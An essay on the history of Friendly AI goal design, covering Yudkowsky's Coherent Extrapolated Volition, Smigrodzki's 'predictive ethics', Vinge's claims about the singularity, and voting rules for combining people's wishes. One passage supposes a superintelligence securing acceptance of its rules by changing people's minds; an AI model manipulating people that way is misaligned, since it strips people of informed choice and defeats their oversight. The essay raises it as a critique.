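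The rule is less clear when obeying a "no" would change almost everything. "Don't let people die of old age" is a prohibition, but an AI that obeyed it would transform human life more than it could by following most positive instructions. To apply the rule, someone has to decide whether it should protect the world as it is or people's freedom to change it.

If there was too much spread and muddle, the AI was to leave the question pending, call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humankind might not want anything coherent. In a comment that appears on the LessWrong page about CEV, he explained that "coherent" means the AI acts only on the parts of people's volitions that agree and holds other options open, not that their volitions do agree. He later gave the example of people who agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to destroy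 them but can't agree about pizza toppings. A Friendly AI should protect them from the paperclip maker and leave the choice of toppings to them.

### The first procedure and the pleasant world

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper uses "dynamic" to mean the process that turns knowledge about people into an estimate of their volition. He proposed CEV as the "initial dynamic", the first such process an AI would run. It would determine what people want to replace it with. They might choose another way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, a constitution or even a god, or they might want no Friendly AI at all. He contrasted the initial dynamic with a "Nice Place to Live", a world that people would inhabit for some time.

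Fixing a procedure instead of an outcome is like writing the rules for a constitutional convention instead of the constitution. Someone can want a constitution to protect free speech without thinking that the rules for choosing delegates should mention it. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and people with lists of values was about whether they were writing the rules or the constitution. Goertzel's principle was meant to guide an AI as it grew, whereas CEV was meant to last only until humankind chose something better.

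Yudkowsky did have ideas about a pleasant world. He wanted the AI to set a few background rules, which would work like laws of nature, and not to optimize every detail of people's lives. People should be able to understand the rules and predict their effects, and there should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time. He called features like these "auxiliary dynamics" and gave seven reasons for keeping them out of the initial dynamic:

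1. They are complex, which makes the AI harder to build.
2. They are guesses, and each one adds a chance of error.
3. They are means to an end.
4. They matter only if humankind wants to live inside its own volition and not somewhere else.
5. A decent initial dynamic must be able to work them out for itself.
6. They often go only one way, since removing them later is harder than adding them would have been.
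7. They are too much fun to speculate about.

The sixth reason is the most important if people are likely to make mistakes. They can add an omitted feature later, but a built-in feature may prevent its own removal. Yudkowsky used this reason to reject starting from each individual's separate volition. The first three reasons support a short initial dynamic, but they don't support CEV in particular, because its clauses are also complex guesses about how to reach an end. The seventh concerns the people having the discussion and has no bearing on what the AI should do.

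Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to rights. He guessed that humankind would choose a successor to CEV with a built-in bill of rights, but he refused to write one himself. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 3% (0.7^10). But leaving out the list also leaves out the correct rights, perhaps seven of them. With no written rights to fall back on, this is safe only if the initial dynamic can discover them, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth reason.

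Yudkowsky himself confused the initial dynamic with the Nice Place to Live until days before publication. He noticed the mistake about two days after writing the original text and left it in the final version with a correction. He also complained there that nothing he had tried to write in three years was still current when he published it.

The correction also changed his view of the rules about coherence, including the extra weight for a "no", which he now thought were auxiliary dynamics. If the initial dynamic always required broad agreement, people might never agree to replace it. He wrote that "Compromise is itself a meta-rule", so people would have to compromise even on whether to drop the requirement to compromise. He considered letting a "sufficiently strong win" rewrite the initial dynamic completely.

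Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) best protects a minority by giving extra weight to a "no". But that extra weight might not apply when humankind chooses the system that replaces CEV, which is when a minority would need it most. Yudkowsky said he was still working on these questions and might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

### A rule with almost no content

If a short initial dynamic is better than a long one, a dynamic with hardly any content might seem better still. Rafal Smigrodzki, a member of SL4, had proposed something like this three months before Yudkowsky's paper. He started from a message by Goertzel (2004), in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, which distinguished between specific rules such as "don't kill people", the systems that generate rules, and abstract principles about what is desirable in the universe.

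In *RE: Ethical theories*, his reply on February 3, Smigrodzki (2004) complained that most of the discussion was still about what its participants liked, such as joyous growth or consistency. He wanted a way to judge ethical systems that did not depend on anyone's desires. He took science as his model, because a scientist can follow the instruction "Create conjectures that come true" without wanting any particular result. His equivalent for ethics was "Formulate rules which will be accepted", which Goertzel reported as "Find rules that will be accepted."

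Smigrodzki called this "predictive ethics" because it predicts what people will think is right. He considered a system good if its rules found wide and stable acceptance, and bad if people rejected them. He counted the physical disappearance of those who follow the rules as one form of rejection. He admitted that this might sound like fatalism, but he thought it helped him reject pleasant ideals that could not last, such as giving unlimited resources to everyone who asks. He thought anarchocapitalism was at least theoretically possible.

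The rule gives a perverse result when people use force to gain acceptance. If a government kills everyone who objects to its laws, and the survivors and their descendants accept them, the laws are good under the rule. A superintelligence could get the same result without killing anyone, by changing people's minds until they accepted whatever it had chosen.

Goertzel liked the rule but had to add a lot to make it usable. Rules can gain acceptance only if there are minds that can accept or reject them, so the first task is to create or maintain a community of such minds. He argued that minds with enough control over their own lives will choose what makes them happy, which brings happiness into the rule. But people also accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion. The community therefore needs increasing knowledge, intelligence and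 self-awareness.

With these additions the rule contained happiness, choice and growth, and Goertzel noted that it was close to Voluntary Joyous Growth. The main difference was that the growth happened in the minds of the community instead of in the universe at large. He suspected Smigrodzki would find this version too "fleshy".

Smigrodzki responded with a version that had even less content. As Goertzel paraphrased it, people should create goals and rules that will achieve those goals if people follow them. This version dropped the requirement of acceptance, which had given other people a choice. Goertzel objected that a psychopath with a consistent plan could satisfy it, although hardly anyone else would accept the plan.

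Goertzel's additions are very similar to the first few clauses of CEV. Both men thought agreement is a good guide only if people understand what they are agreeing to and know themselves reasonably well. But Goertzel's community would actually have to become wiser, which could take generations, while Yudkowsky's AI would estimate in advance what people would say if they were wiser.

### Slavery and the argument from moral growth

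Acting on such an estimate makes sense only if people's extrapolated values are likely to be better than their present ones. Yudkowsky argued that they are, because morality had improved greatly over the last few thousand years. His examples were slavery and the rule that black Americans ride in the back of the bus, which ended so soon before he was born that the thought still chilled him. Our generation probably has blind spots too, and an AI that preserved our present values would preserve those blind spots. An AI should therefore try to discover what we would be ashamed of and stop it now.

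Yudkowsky concluded from this that "something about humanity's post-Singularity future will horrify us," and he considered this guaranteed precisely because things would get better. He asked readers to imagine Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He suggested that future people might abandon private property, upload everyone whether they liked it or not, or even make rape legal. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and this made him unsure whether programmers should check the result before starting the AI.

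The historical record supports the first part of this argument quite well. Many earlier societies were confident about practices that we now condemn, and we have no special reason to think we are the first to get everything right. Goertzel accepted this too, noting in February 2004 that the mass of humanity had changed its ethical beliefs many times and had often thought slavery was ethical. But he drew nearly the opposite lesson, that an AI should start from Voluntary Joyous Growth and not from current human nature, because most people have been so badly wrong. On whether people in the past might have rejected slavery after enough information and discussion, he said only "Perhaps this is the case."

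The record is much weaker evidence that moral change is usually improvement. We judge the past by our own values, so any series of changes that ended with those values would look like progress. If values drifted at random, people in every century would still think their ancestors had been wrong about whatever had changed. Values have also changed in ways that almost everyone now condemns. Germany gave Jews equal legal rights in 1871 and took away their citizenship in 1935. A German of 1871 who wanted to defer to the judgment of later generations would have had to choose which one, because they disagreed.

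Yudkowsky later made much the same point: "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." He imagined the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and asked what they could have done instead. Telling it to predict the values of people a thousand years later would not be enough, because the AI would influence those people, and if it did nothing, they might alter their own brains and accidentally reduce themselves to mindless bliss. He thought the Greeks needed an abstract test for which changes to trust, such as whether people would change their minds after learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding themselves better.

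This argument is more convincing than the one from history because it concerns what caused a change, not just when it happened. Slavery is still an awkward example for it, because enslaved people objected all along without needing to think faster or know more philosophy. Slavery lasted because they lacked the power to end it. That suggests an AI should take everyone's wishes into account, as CEV does for all living humans, but it gives less support for trusting an estimate of what those people would think after a long extrapolation. Under CEV, chimpanzees' wishes would also count only if humans chose to count them.

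If almost every good future would horrify us, our horror is weak evidence of whether a future is good. Suppose a good future has a 95% chance of horrifying us, a bad one has a 99% chance, and we consider the two equally likely. If we look and are horrified, the probability that the future is good falls only from 50% to about 49%. But this assumes that all horror is alike. People in 1800 could have come to accept interracial marriage by learning that their beliefs about race were false. It is hard to think of any fact that would make legal rape acceptable, so anyone who saw that outcome would have good reason to suspect the extrapolation had gone wrong.

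CEV also relies on horror. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check whether people would later look back with revulsion on what we do now, and wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The AI would therefore give heavy weight to our later selves' horror at the present, but might treat our horror at their world as mere culture shock. That is reasonable if they know better than we do. But if the AI has extrapolated them badly, it will be ignoring the people who could have pointed out the error.

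### Yudkowsky's later view of CEV

Yudkowsky called his CEV essay obsolete because it confused the initial dynamic with the Nice Place to Live, but he also said that the text wasn't "too far from the mark". An old LessWrong wiki page exaggerates this when it claims that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after he published it.

Yudkowsky still held to this approach in 2008. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a summary of his views, describes combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole human species, meaning the views people would settle on once their principles and judgments fitted together. The AI would then replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support. Yudkowsky also described the future he would personally like, in which a superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs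 it. But he considered himself "barred" from programming this into an AI. One reader complained in the comments that there had been no visible progress since 2004.

By 2023, Yudkowsky was presenting CEV as the ideal use of a superintelligence, but only for people who were extremely confident they could give it a very complicated goal. He did not think it was suitable for the first AI anyone built, because the AI would have to act on its own in an open-ended way and its goal would refer back to itself. Even "know more" was hard to specify, so the programmers might first need an AI that could learn what people meant by their instructions. If powerful AI was twenty years away or less, he thought it wiser to build one that could carry out a limited task and get humanity out of immediate danger. People could agree in advance to try CEV afterward.

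A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 was more pessimistic. It described a fault that Thomas Cederborg had found in a model by Bostrom for combining people's wishes. In the model, delegates bargain, and if the bargaining fails, a random delegate becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. For an ordinary person, the random choice then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That person would do better to let the 1% use all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create the hell.

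Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a mistake, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He thought implementing it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try", even with a long time to deliberate.

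## How much of life after the singularity can be foreseen

The case for describing a good future depends on people being able to foresee, at least roughly, where some of their choices will lead. Transhumanists who thought this was impossible usually relied on Vinge, but he stated his claim in several ways, some of which allow much more foresight than others.

### What Vinge claimed

Vinge first described the difficulty of foreseeing life after the singularity as a problem for writers. In a review of *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), Leggiere quotes him as saying that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself falling over an abyss. Vinge thought the best that writers could do was "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge", like a surfer at the front of a board. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, found the same breakdown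 of extrapolation in his fiction. In *Across Realtime*, a few people spend years cut off from time and return to find everyone else gone. They work out that innovations that once took years had come to take months and then days, until the record stopped.

The claim that life after the singularity can't be foreseen has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, people can say nothing about the world after the singularity. On the weak reading, they can't predict the particular acts of a mind greater than their own, but they may still know something about the results. For example, a beginner playing chess against a world champion can be almost certain that she will lose, even though she can't predict his next move. If she could always predict it, she would play as well as he does.

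Vinge's language often supports the strong reading. In 1993 he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and his critics quoted another remark, that things beyond it are "completely unknowable". But he also made many guesses in the 1993 essay about what lies beyond. He expected greater minds to have uses for minds of about human ability, some of which might only process signals. He also thought people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", like someone starting an avalanche, although the right push might not be clear. Both ideas are hard to reconcile with the strong reading.

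### The 1998 discussion

In September 1998 Robin Hanson organized a public discussion to examine the claim. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it, so Hanson invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From September 6 to 20 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. In earlier conversations, most people had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. This time, Vinge noticed, people most often criticized the idea that life after the singularity is unknowable.

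Bostrom separated three claims that people had been treating as one: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. He regretted that some people had made the last claim part of the definition of the singularity, because this created "a mental block". Taken seriously, the claim meant that nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, so people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had complained that the claim ended discussions the way "It is the Will of God" ends them among believers. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyze what came next.

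These complaints are about the effects of believing the claim, which could be true even if it discourages people. Hanson also gave a reason to think it is false. Vinge had compared people trying to understand post-humans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly about anything, while humans can and already have several sciences of the mind. Someone could therefore explain a new kind of mind to humans, even if they lacked the concepts at first. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities" rather than ending at a wall.

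Damien Sullivan, another commenter, argued that a person with enough time and data could understand anything a greater mind did, because people can carry out any computation one step at a time. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a process that only a machine with at least a quintillion (10^18) internal states could reproduce. The human brain has about 10^14 synapses, so even if each could represent one state, the brain would cover only one state in ten thousand. On this argument, a person could follow every step with a pencil and still not understand the whole process.

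Yudkowsky was right that following a process isn't the same as understanding it, but his example shows only that some facts about a greater mind would be too large for us to understand. He also said that its effects on people might obey "a few simple rules that anyone can understand", and that he might even bet on it. Hal Finney similarly argued that a butterfly understands nothing about human society, but its instinct to avoid large animals protects it from people with nets. Butterflies evolved that instinct over many generations of contact with large animals, though, and people have no such experience with a superintelligence.

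David Brin, a science-fiction writer, saw the singularity as the latest of many hopes for transcendence, after Marxism, eugenics, cheap nuclear power and space colonies. He still expected one, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to want a singularity but not evidence that one will come. He also thought people could still argue about what type they wanted. They might merge into a single mind or remain individuals, and they might be able to design artificial successors who thought of themselves as human.

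Max More mainly questioned how fast change would come. He thought a superintelligence would still need experiments, money and people's cooperation, so physical and social change would take years even if the superintelligence appeared suddenly. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, the future would be easier to foresee, because people could correct their forecasts as events unfolded.

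### What might still constrain a greater mind

Several commenters argued that a greater mind would have to obey some of the rules we already know. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, first argued that prediction doesn't require certainty. Nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole in the 1996 American election, but people could reasonably give it a very high probability. He thought people could also predict something about the world after the singularity if they had grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. One way to find such grounds is to rule out futures that would break known rules. As far as physicists know, for example, no signal can travel faster than light. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve certain problems efficiently.

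Physical limits apply to every mind, but people can infer very little from them about how anyone would live. Nielsen admitted he wasn't sure whether people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

Economics and natural selection allow more predictions, but only under certain conditions. If many minds copy themselves and compete for limited resources, those best at surviving and copying will become the majority, whatever most of them wanted at first. Bostrom agreed that competition would make some behavior predictable, but suspected there might not be several competitors. A single superintelligence in control of everything could prevent this kind of selection. Yudkowsky's 1998 list of things that would "definitely be eliminated" included evolution and game theory, the study of how agents act when the result depends on each other's choices. He asked whether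 there would be limited resources, or even more than one agent. Using economics to predict the world after the singularity therefore assumes that no single mind will control it.

The main constraint Bostrom himself proposed was values. He argued that the first superintelligence will get its values from the people who create it, keep those values, and have the power to reshape the world to fit them. He called this the track hypothesis because it implies that the future has a few possible tracks, each ending in a world that maximizes one value. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to make park benches implausible only because it was hard to see why anyone would build one.

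Bostrom's prediction was closer to Yudkowsky's later view than anything Yudkowsky wrote that year. But it depends on the creators succeeding, and Bostrom set aside the possibility of a serious mistake. If the creators make one, we can't infer much about the outcome from what they value. Bostrom also accepted that people could know which value would win and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would maximize it, or to imagine how living in that world would feel.

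Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had written that those who passed through a singularity would still have to contend with the laws of the universe, and wouldn't fly faster than light. Vinge's best answer was that some of the barriers that look immutable might be "misconceptions on our part". One of Nielsen's examples supports both sides. In 1982 physicists proved that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts known since the 1920s. The proof shows that people can discover limits on technologies nobody has built, but also that physicists can use a theory for half a century without noticing a limit it implies. The chance of a mistake is a reason to be less confident in each constraint, but it doesn't make every future equally likely.

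Vinge called a "mild form" of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable, "still very credible". His intuition still favored the strong version, but he conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He now imagined a creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a human's but which had extraordinarily good intuition, because so much more was going on beneath its consciousness. If the change came slowly, he wrote, it was "a matter of life and death" that people speculate about what superhumans might be like. He attached a scenario of his own as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

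In *Singularity*, posted to the list on September 16, Vinge (1998) said that his idea left the form of the post-human world unspecified. He then said he thought the most likely scenario was a very hard takeoff, an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to criticize. He now gave up, and thought Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

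Both men partly kept their positions. When Hanson later published an essay on the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part. Hanson noted that the printed text was bolder than his last draft. He had written in the draft that the coming economy "may follow" an upheaval as dramatic as the industrial revolution, but in print he expected a more dramatic one.

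### Yudkowsky's sixteen guesses

Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that the singularity was beyond human comprehension, and took his own ignorance as a reason to leave the choice of goals to a greater mind. But in the same document he listed sixteen reasons why superintelligences might have little or nothing to do with humans, or might preserve the world as it is. He called them Zone Barriers, after a Vinge novel in which how intelligent a mind can be depends on where it is in the galaxy. He rated them in words instead of numbers.

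| Yudkowsky's rating | Reasons |
| --- | --- |
| Moderate probability | Superintelligences leave our universe for a better place; they become certain that life is meaningless and stop acting |
| Low probability | A pact among superintelligences reserves resources for the species that create them; they keep old versions of upgraded people running |
| Slightly plausible | Our world is a simulation; superintelligences prefer to live near strong gravity; progress stalls at mildly superhuman minds |
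| Very slightly plausible | All humans upgrade together, slowly; the owners of nanotechnology confiscate advanced technology for a thousand years; people have immortal souls; rival superintelligences block each other's plans for Earth; superintelligences keep arbitrary goals |
| Not plausible | Our world is already the ultimate good; great intelligence works only at the edge of the galaxy; intelligence has a low upper limit; superintelligences stay but refuse on principle to interfere |

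Some of these guesses are specific. One is that, under the pact, each superintelligence would give its creators a quintillionth of its capacity, because one species in a quintillion might be able to check how earlier superintelligences had behaved before it created its own.

Judged by his later work, Yudkowsky identified the right possibility in 1998 but badly misjudged how likely it was. He gave arbitrary goals, "perhaps even goals programmed into them by humans", one of the lowest ratings and warned that nobody must try it. Yet that entry covers both the Friendly AI he later hoped for and the single-minded machine he later feared. He also gave up one of his two favorites, the superintelligence that stops acting.

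Yudkowsky recognized that his guesses depended on the singularity coming through a self-improving AI. On September 11, 1998, he told the list that if it came instead through improvements to human brains, his description of such an AI and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant", however rational they had seemed.

### Why detail counts against a forecast

Every feature added to a forecast is another way for it to be wrong. As in the calculation for Yudkowsky's ten rights, ten independent features that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being correct. But the features may not be independent. If one kind of superintelligence would bring about nearly all of them, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all are correct could be much closer to 80%, though never higher than the chance of the least likely feature.

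The archive of old selves in Yudkowsky's list, for example, requires that people get upgraded, that nothing of the old personality survives beyond some point, that computing power is plentiful, and that somebody wants to keep the earlier versions running. Even if each condition had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 6%.

Adding detail often makes a forecast feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in an experiment published in 1983. Their subjects were 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The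 geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and the invasion together.

The second event can't be more likely than the first, because whenever both things happen, the suspension happens. No one directly contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. The invasion probably makes the story easier to believe because it gives the two governments a reason to break off relations. Yudkowsky's account of how a Sysop might come about could have the same effect on a reader. The nanotechnology, the microscopic robots and the offer to upload everyone make the story easier to imagine, although each added step makes it less likely to happen in exactly that way.

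Scenarios can still be useful despite the experiment's result. The first group may have given a low estimate partly because they hadn't thought of Poland, and a scenario can remind people of such possibilities. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, recommended using scenarios this way. He told his audience to work out several credible ones and watch for symptoms of each, rather than buy "a single grand projection", and to admit that this would not cover every surprise.

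Wishes are different, because a person who hopes for ten things hasn't made a mistake if she gets only eight. With the same ten independent features at 80% each, she gets eight on average and has about an 88% chance of getting at least seven. Detail can also make a wish better. "Abolish suffering without killing anyone" is less likely to come true than "abolish suffering", but is a much better instruction to give a superintelligence.

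The arithmetic does matter to a wish if its parts are worthless on their own. Yudkowsky made a claim of this kind in 2009, when he argued that losing one human value, such as the wish for new experiences, could ruin the future. People can also be mistaken about what they are wishing for. Vinge could imagine living for a thousand years or even ten thousand, but thought that to live for a billion he would have to become "something much, much greater". He didn't object to this, but said that the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed". If people's values improve as they learn more, they may also stop wanting some of what they wish for now.

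### The record of dated predictions

The early transhumanists' predictions about when the singularity would come are the easiest to check. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) thought Vinge's view was radical because of its timing. Most people accept that enormous changes to minds are possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought they were likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

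The earliest predictions were wrong. In 1965 Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Worley reported that the nearest predictions of a hard takeoff fell between 2005 and 2010. None came true. He gave other dates up to about 2030, and thought that if all else failed, people could find a suitable AI by 2040 by having a computer try one program after another. In July 2010 Vinge still stood by his range of 2005 to 2030 (*The Technological Singularity*, 2010), which has about four years left as of October 2026.

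Vinge's 1998 prediction about programming methods held up better. He proposed that people could tell from these methods whether a singularity was coming. He expected programmers to fail with very large systems if they kept specifying in detail how software behaves. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing out every rule, now underlie the most capable AI systems and fit this description quite well.

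The most important prediction is that AI would speed up the work of improving AI. In 1998 Yudkowsky described the conditions under which this improvement would run away. If each gain in an AI's intelligence lets it make a further gain *k* times as large, the total improvement depends on *k*. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to a total of 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...), and the AI stalls. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck for a while with *k* below 1 and then pass the human level in "a sharp snap upwards".

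By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the programming and research that goes into their successors, so *k* is above zero. This supports Good's basic idea better than any evidence available in 1998. But people still direct the work, so it doesn't show that *k* has reached 1. Hanson's objection from the 1998 discussion also still applies, that researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones may be harder.

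Even a value above 1 would mean only that a superintelligence was probably coming. It wouldn't show what the superintelligence would want, whether it would have competitors, or how it would treat people. Nobody can yet check Bostrom's track hypothesis or Worley's expectation of an end to pain against events, because both concern a world that doesn't exist. The missed dates are a reason to discount the confidence of the people who gave them, but they don't show in which direction those people were wrong about life after the singularity.

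## Whether leaving goals open already decides the outcome

People who choose only a procedure now, out of modesty about how little they can foresee of life after the singularity, may still be deciding the outcome. If different procedures lead to different futures, whoever picks the procedure also picks the future. Yudkowsky admitted as much in his 2004 paper on CEV: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

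The programmers would decide whose wishes the AI counts, how it works out what those people would want, and how it combines the results. Yudkowsky thought different starting procedures might all lead to about the same place, or to different "self-consistent attractors", stable end points that are each the best by their own standard. He didn't mind which, as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live."

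Yudkowsky concedes more with that condition than with the sentence about decisions. Calling several end points acceptable requires a standard that doesn't come from any of the procedures. He had at least a rough standard of this kind and relied on it here, though he kept it out of the AI.

He denied that the programmers would be ruling the world, because their choices would concern computer programs and training games, not which country gets Alsace-Lorraine. This differs from writing a list of values, because a programmer who can't tell whom a rule will favor can't use it to favor himself. But the rule may still have enormous consequences, just as a fair coin toss can decide who inherits a house.

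To show that his choice was fair, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. The best they can offer is advice they would also want from him, which is to distrust his present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky said he followed the advice he would give the terrorists.

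*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes CEV for assuming that humanity has a hidden common goal, which an AI must help it discover. In its reading of Yudkowsky's story, the fundamentalists and the atheist find that they share a single extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky claimed less. His terrorists hope that everyone who learns enough will see the light of Islam, which he presumably doesn't expect. The two sides agree on a method but disagree about what it will produce, so at least one will be disappointed. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether two such careful projects would have anything left to fight over.

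### Three people and three futures

Even if everyone agrees to include the whole world's wishes, they still have to decide how to combine them. Goertzel raised this problem in February 2004 with Yudkowsky's earlier idea of "humaneness". He suspected that what counted as humane might depend on "the specific algorithm that you use to sum together the wishes" of different people, and he left the choice of algorithm to a more scientific study of ethics.

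A small example supports him. Suppose an AI has worked out what three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought for as long as they liked. They would still disagree about three futures, which they score from 0 to 10.

| | Settle the galaxy | Stay on Earth | Divide humanity between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 |
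| Cleo | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 21 | 13 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Settling the galaxy wins a majority vote because Ada and Ben both prefer it to either alternative. Staying on Earth has the highest total score because Cleo badly wants it and Ada likes it almost as much as her favorite. Protecting whoever does worst means dividing humanity. All three rules treat people equally, in that swapping their names changes nothing, so we can't use the terrorists' advice to choose among them.

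CEV is closest to adding up the scores, because it counts how strongly people want things. But adding requires a common scale, and it is hard to say what would show that Cleo's 10 is as strong a wish as Ada's. Suppose the AI rescales each person's scores so that their worst future gets 0 and their best gets 10, to stop people with intense feelings from dominating. The totals become 20 for settling the galaxy, 18 for staying on Earth and 10.7 for dividing, so settling the galaxy now wins, although nobody's wishes have changed.

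Yudkowsky answered doubts about the starting procedure by saying that people could use it to choose a better one. In this example, if all three care only about which future they get, they keep whichever rule they start with. If they start with majority vote, Ada and Ben vote to keep it because it leads to the future they both prefer. If they start by adding up scores, that rule wins with 21. If they start by protecting whoever does worst, they keep that rule too. Each rule is therefore an attractor of the kind Yudkowsky thought possible.

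He could reply that real people also care whether a rule is fair, and that after enough thought they might agree on one regardless of how it affected them. If so, the choice of starting rule matters much less. But nobody can confirm this before running the procedure, and running it requires someone to have already chosen a starting rule.

AI developers now make choices like this. They commonly train a chatbot by asking many people which of two answers is better, then rewarding the model for producing answers like the winners. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this already amounts to a voting rule, often one that nobody intended, called the Borda count. It gives an option a point for every alternative it beats on each person's list. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers ways to choose the rule deliberately,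 such as maximizing total welfare while limiting harm to any person or group.

A minimum score like that would help Ben, but someone has to set it. If the minimum is 1, staying on Earth still has the highest total, but if it is 3, the division is the only option left.

### Wishes that are unwise, or don't agree

Goertzel was also afraid that people would agree on something he thought harmful, such as belief in God. He accepted that enough information and discussion might free them from their delusions, but he saw no political institution that could lead such a discussion. An AI might be able to lead it, but it would need goals of its own to start with.

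Hibbard made nearly the same complaint in December 2005. He wrote that the plan relied on a mature superintelligence to discover its values, without saying what values would motivate it while it matured. He didn't believe that anyone could build an efficient intelligence without reinforcement learning, which needs something to reward from the beginning.

Both men were right that the AI needs some goals before it has humanity's answer. Yudkowsky's rule that an unsure AI should stop or call a programmer limits the damage from bad early goals, but only if the AI notices that it is unsure. An AI that has learned a slightly wrong idea of what "knowing more" means could be quite confident in its answer.

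Goertzel's solution was to start with Voluntary Joyous Growth. He argued that if a humane AI would make people happier and help them grow, and they chose to have one, an AI following his principle would build it anyway. Yudkowsky could make the reverse argument, since CEV would adopt Goertzel's principle if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on it. But Goertzel's AI would weigh people's choice against growth before agreeing to the change, while Yudkowsky's would weigh it only against what other people wanted.

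Hibbard doubted that people's wishes would agree on anything. A prediction of the future is a range of possibilities with different probabilities, and he thought there might be no single collective volition that held across the whole range. He could also hardly imagine a prediction in which the volition converged, since the laws of physics aren't settled.

This requires more agreement than CEV does, since the AI would act only where people's wishes agreed. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it, which would require them to agree on a few urgent matters but not to settle the laws of physics. If they agreed on nothing, the AI would shut down.

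Hibbard's stronger point was that if the AI shuts down, nothing prevents another group from building a superintelligence in some other way. He thought Google or the US Department of Defense would probably be ahead of the Singularity Institute in any case. Yudkowsky could hardly disagree, since he had warned in the same paper that careless programmers will destroy the Earth if nobody stops them. He wrote that people could say no at any point before the AI's final start and "humanity will be no worse off than before". But if careless programmers were already ahead, shutting down would leave the choice of goals to them.

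Hibbard was mostly wrong in his other charge, that CEV assumed a "final" state of humanity. Yudkowsky meant CEV to be temporary, to give people "a breathing space to grow up", and he expected their direct votes to gradually replace it as they became wiser.

Yudkowsky himself used the word "final," as Hibbard did, when he wrote of "self-consistent final dynamics" and of an "extrapolated final outcome" that somebody might inspect. A series of replacements can end, because a procedure that keeps producing itself as its own replacement is final in practice, even if its authors called it temporary. The paper neither assumes this will happen nor rules it out.

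### Starting from individuals

One way to avoid combining people's wishes is to let each person's volition govern only that person. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good arrangement to end up with but a bad one to start from. Nobody would have the authority to change the rules between people, such as how they divide resources or who counts as a person, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right on the first try. Yudkowsky called this step a "one-way hatch" because people who decide together could later choose to live separately, but once the system had separated them, they couldn't decide to go back.

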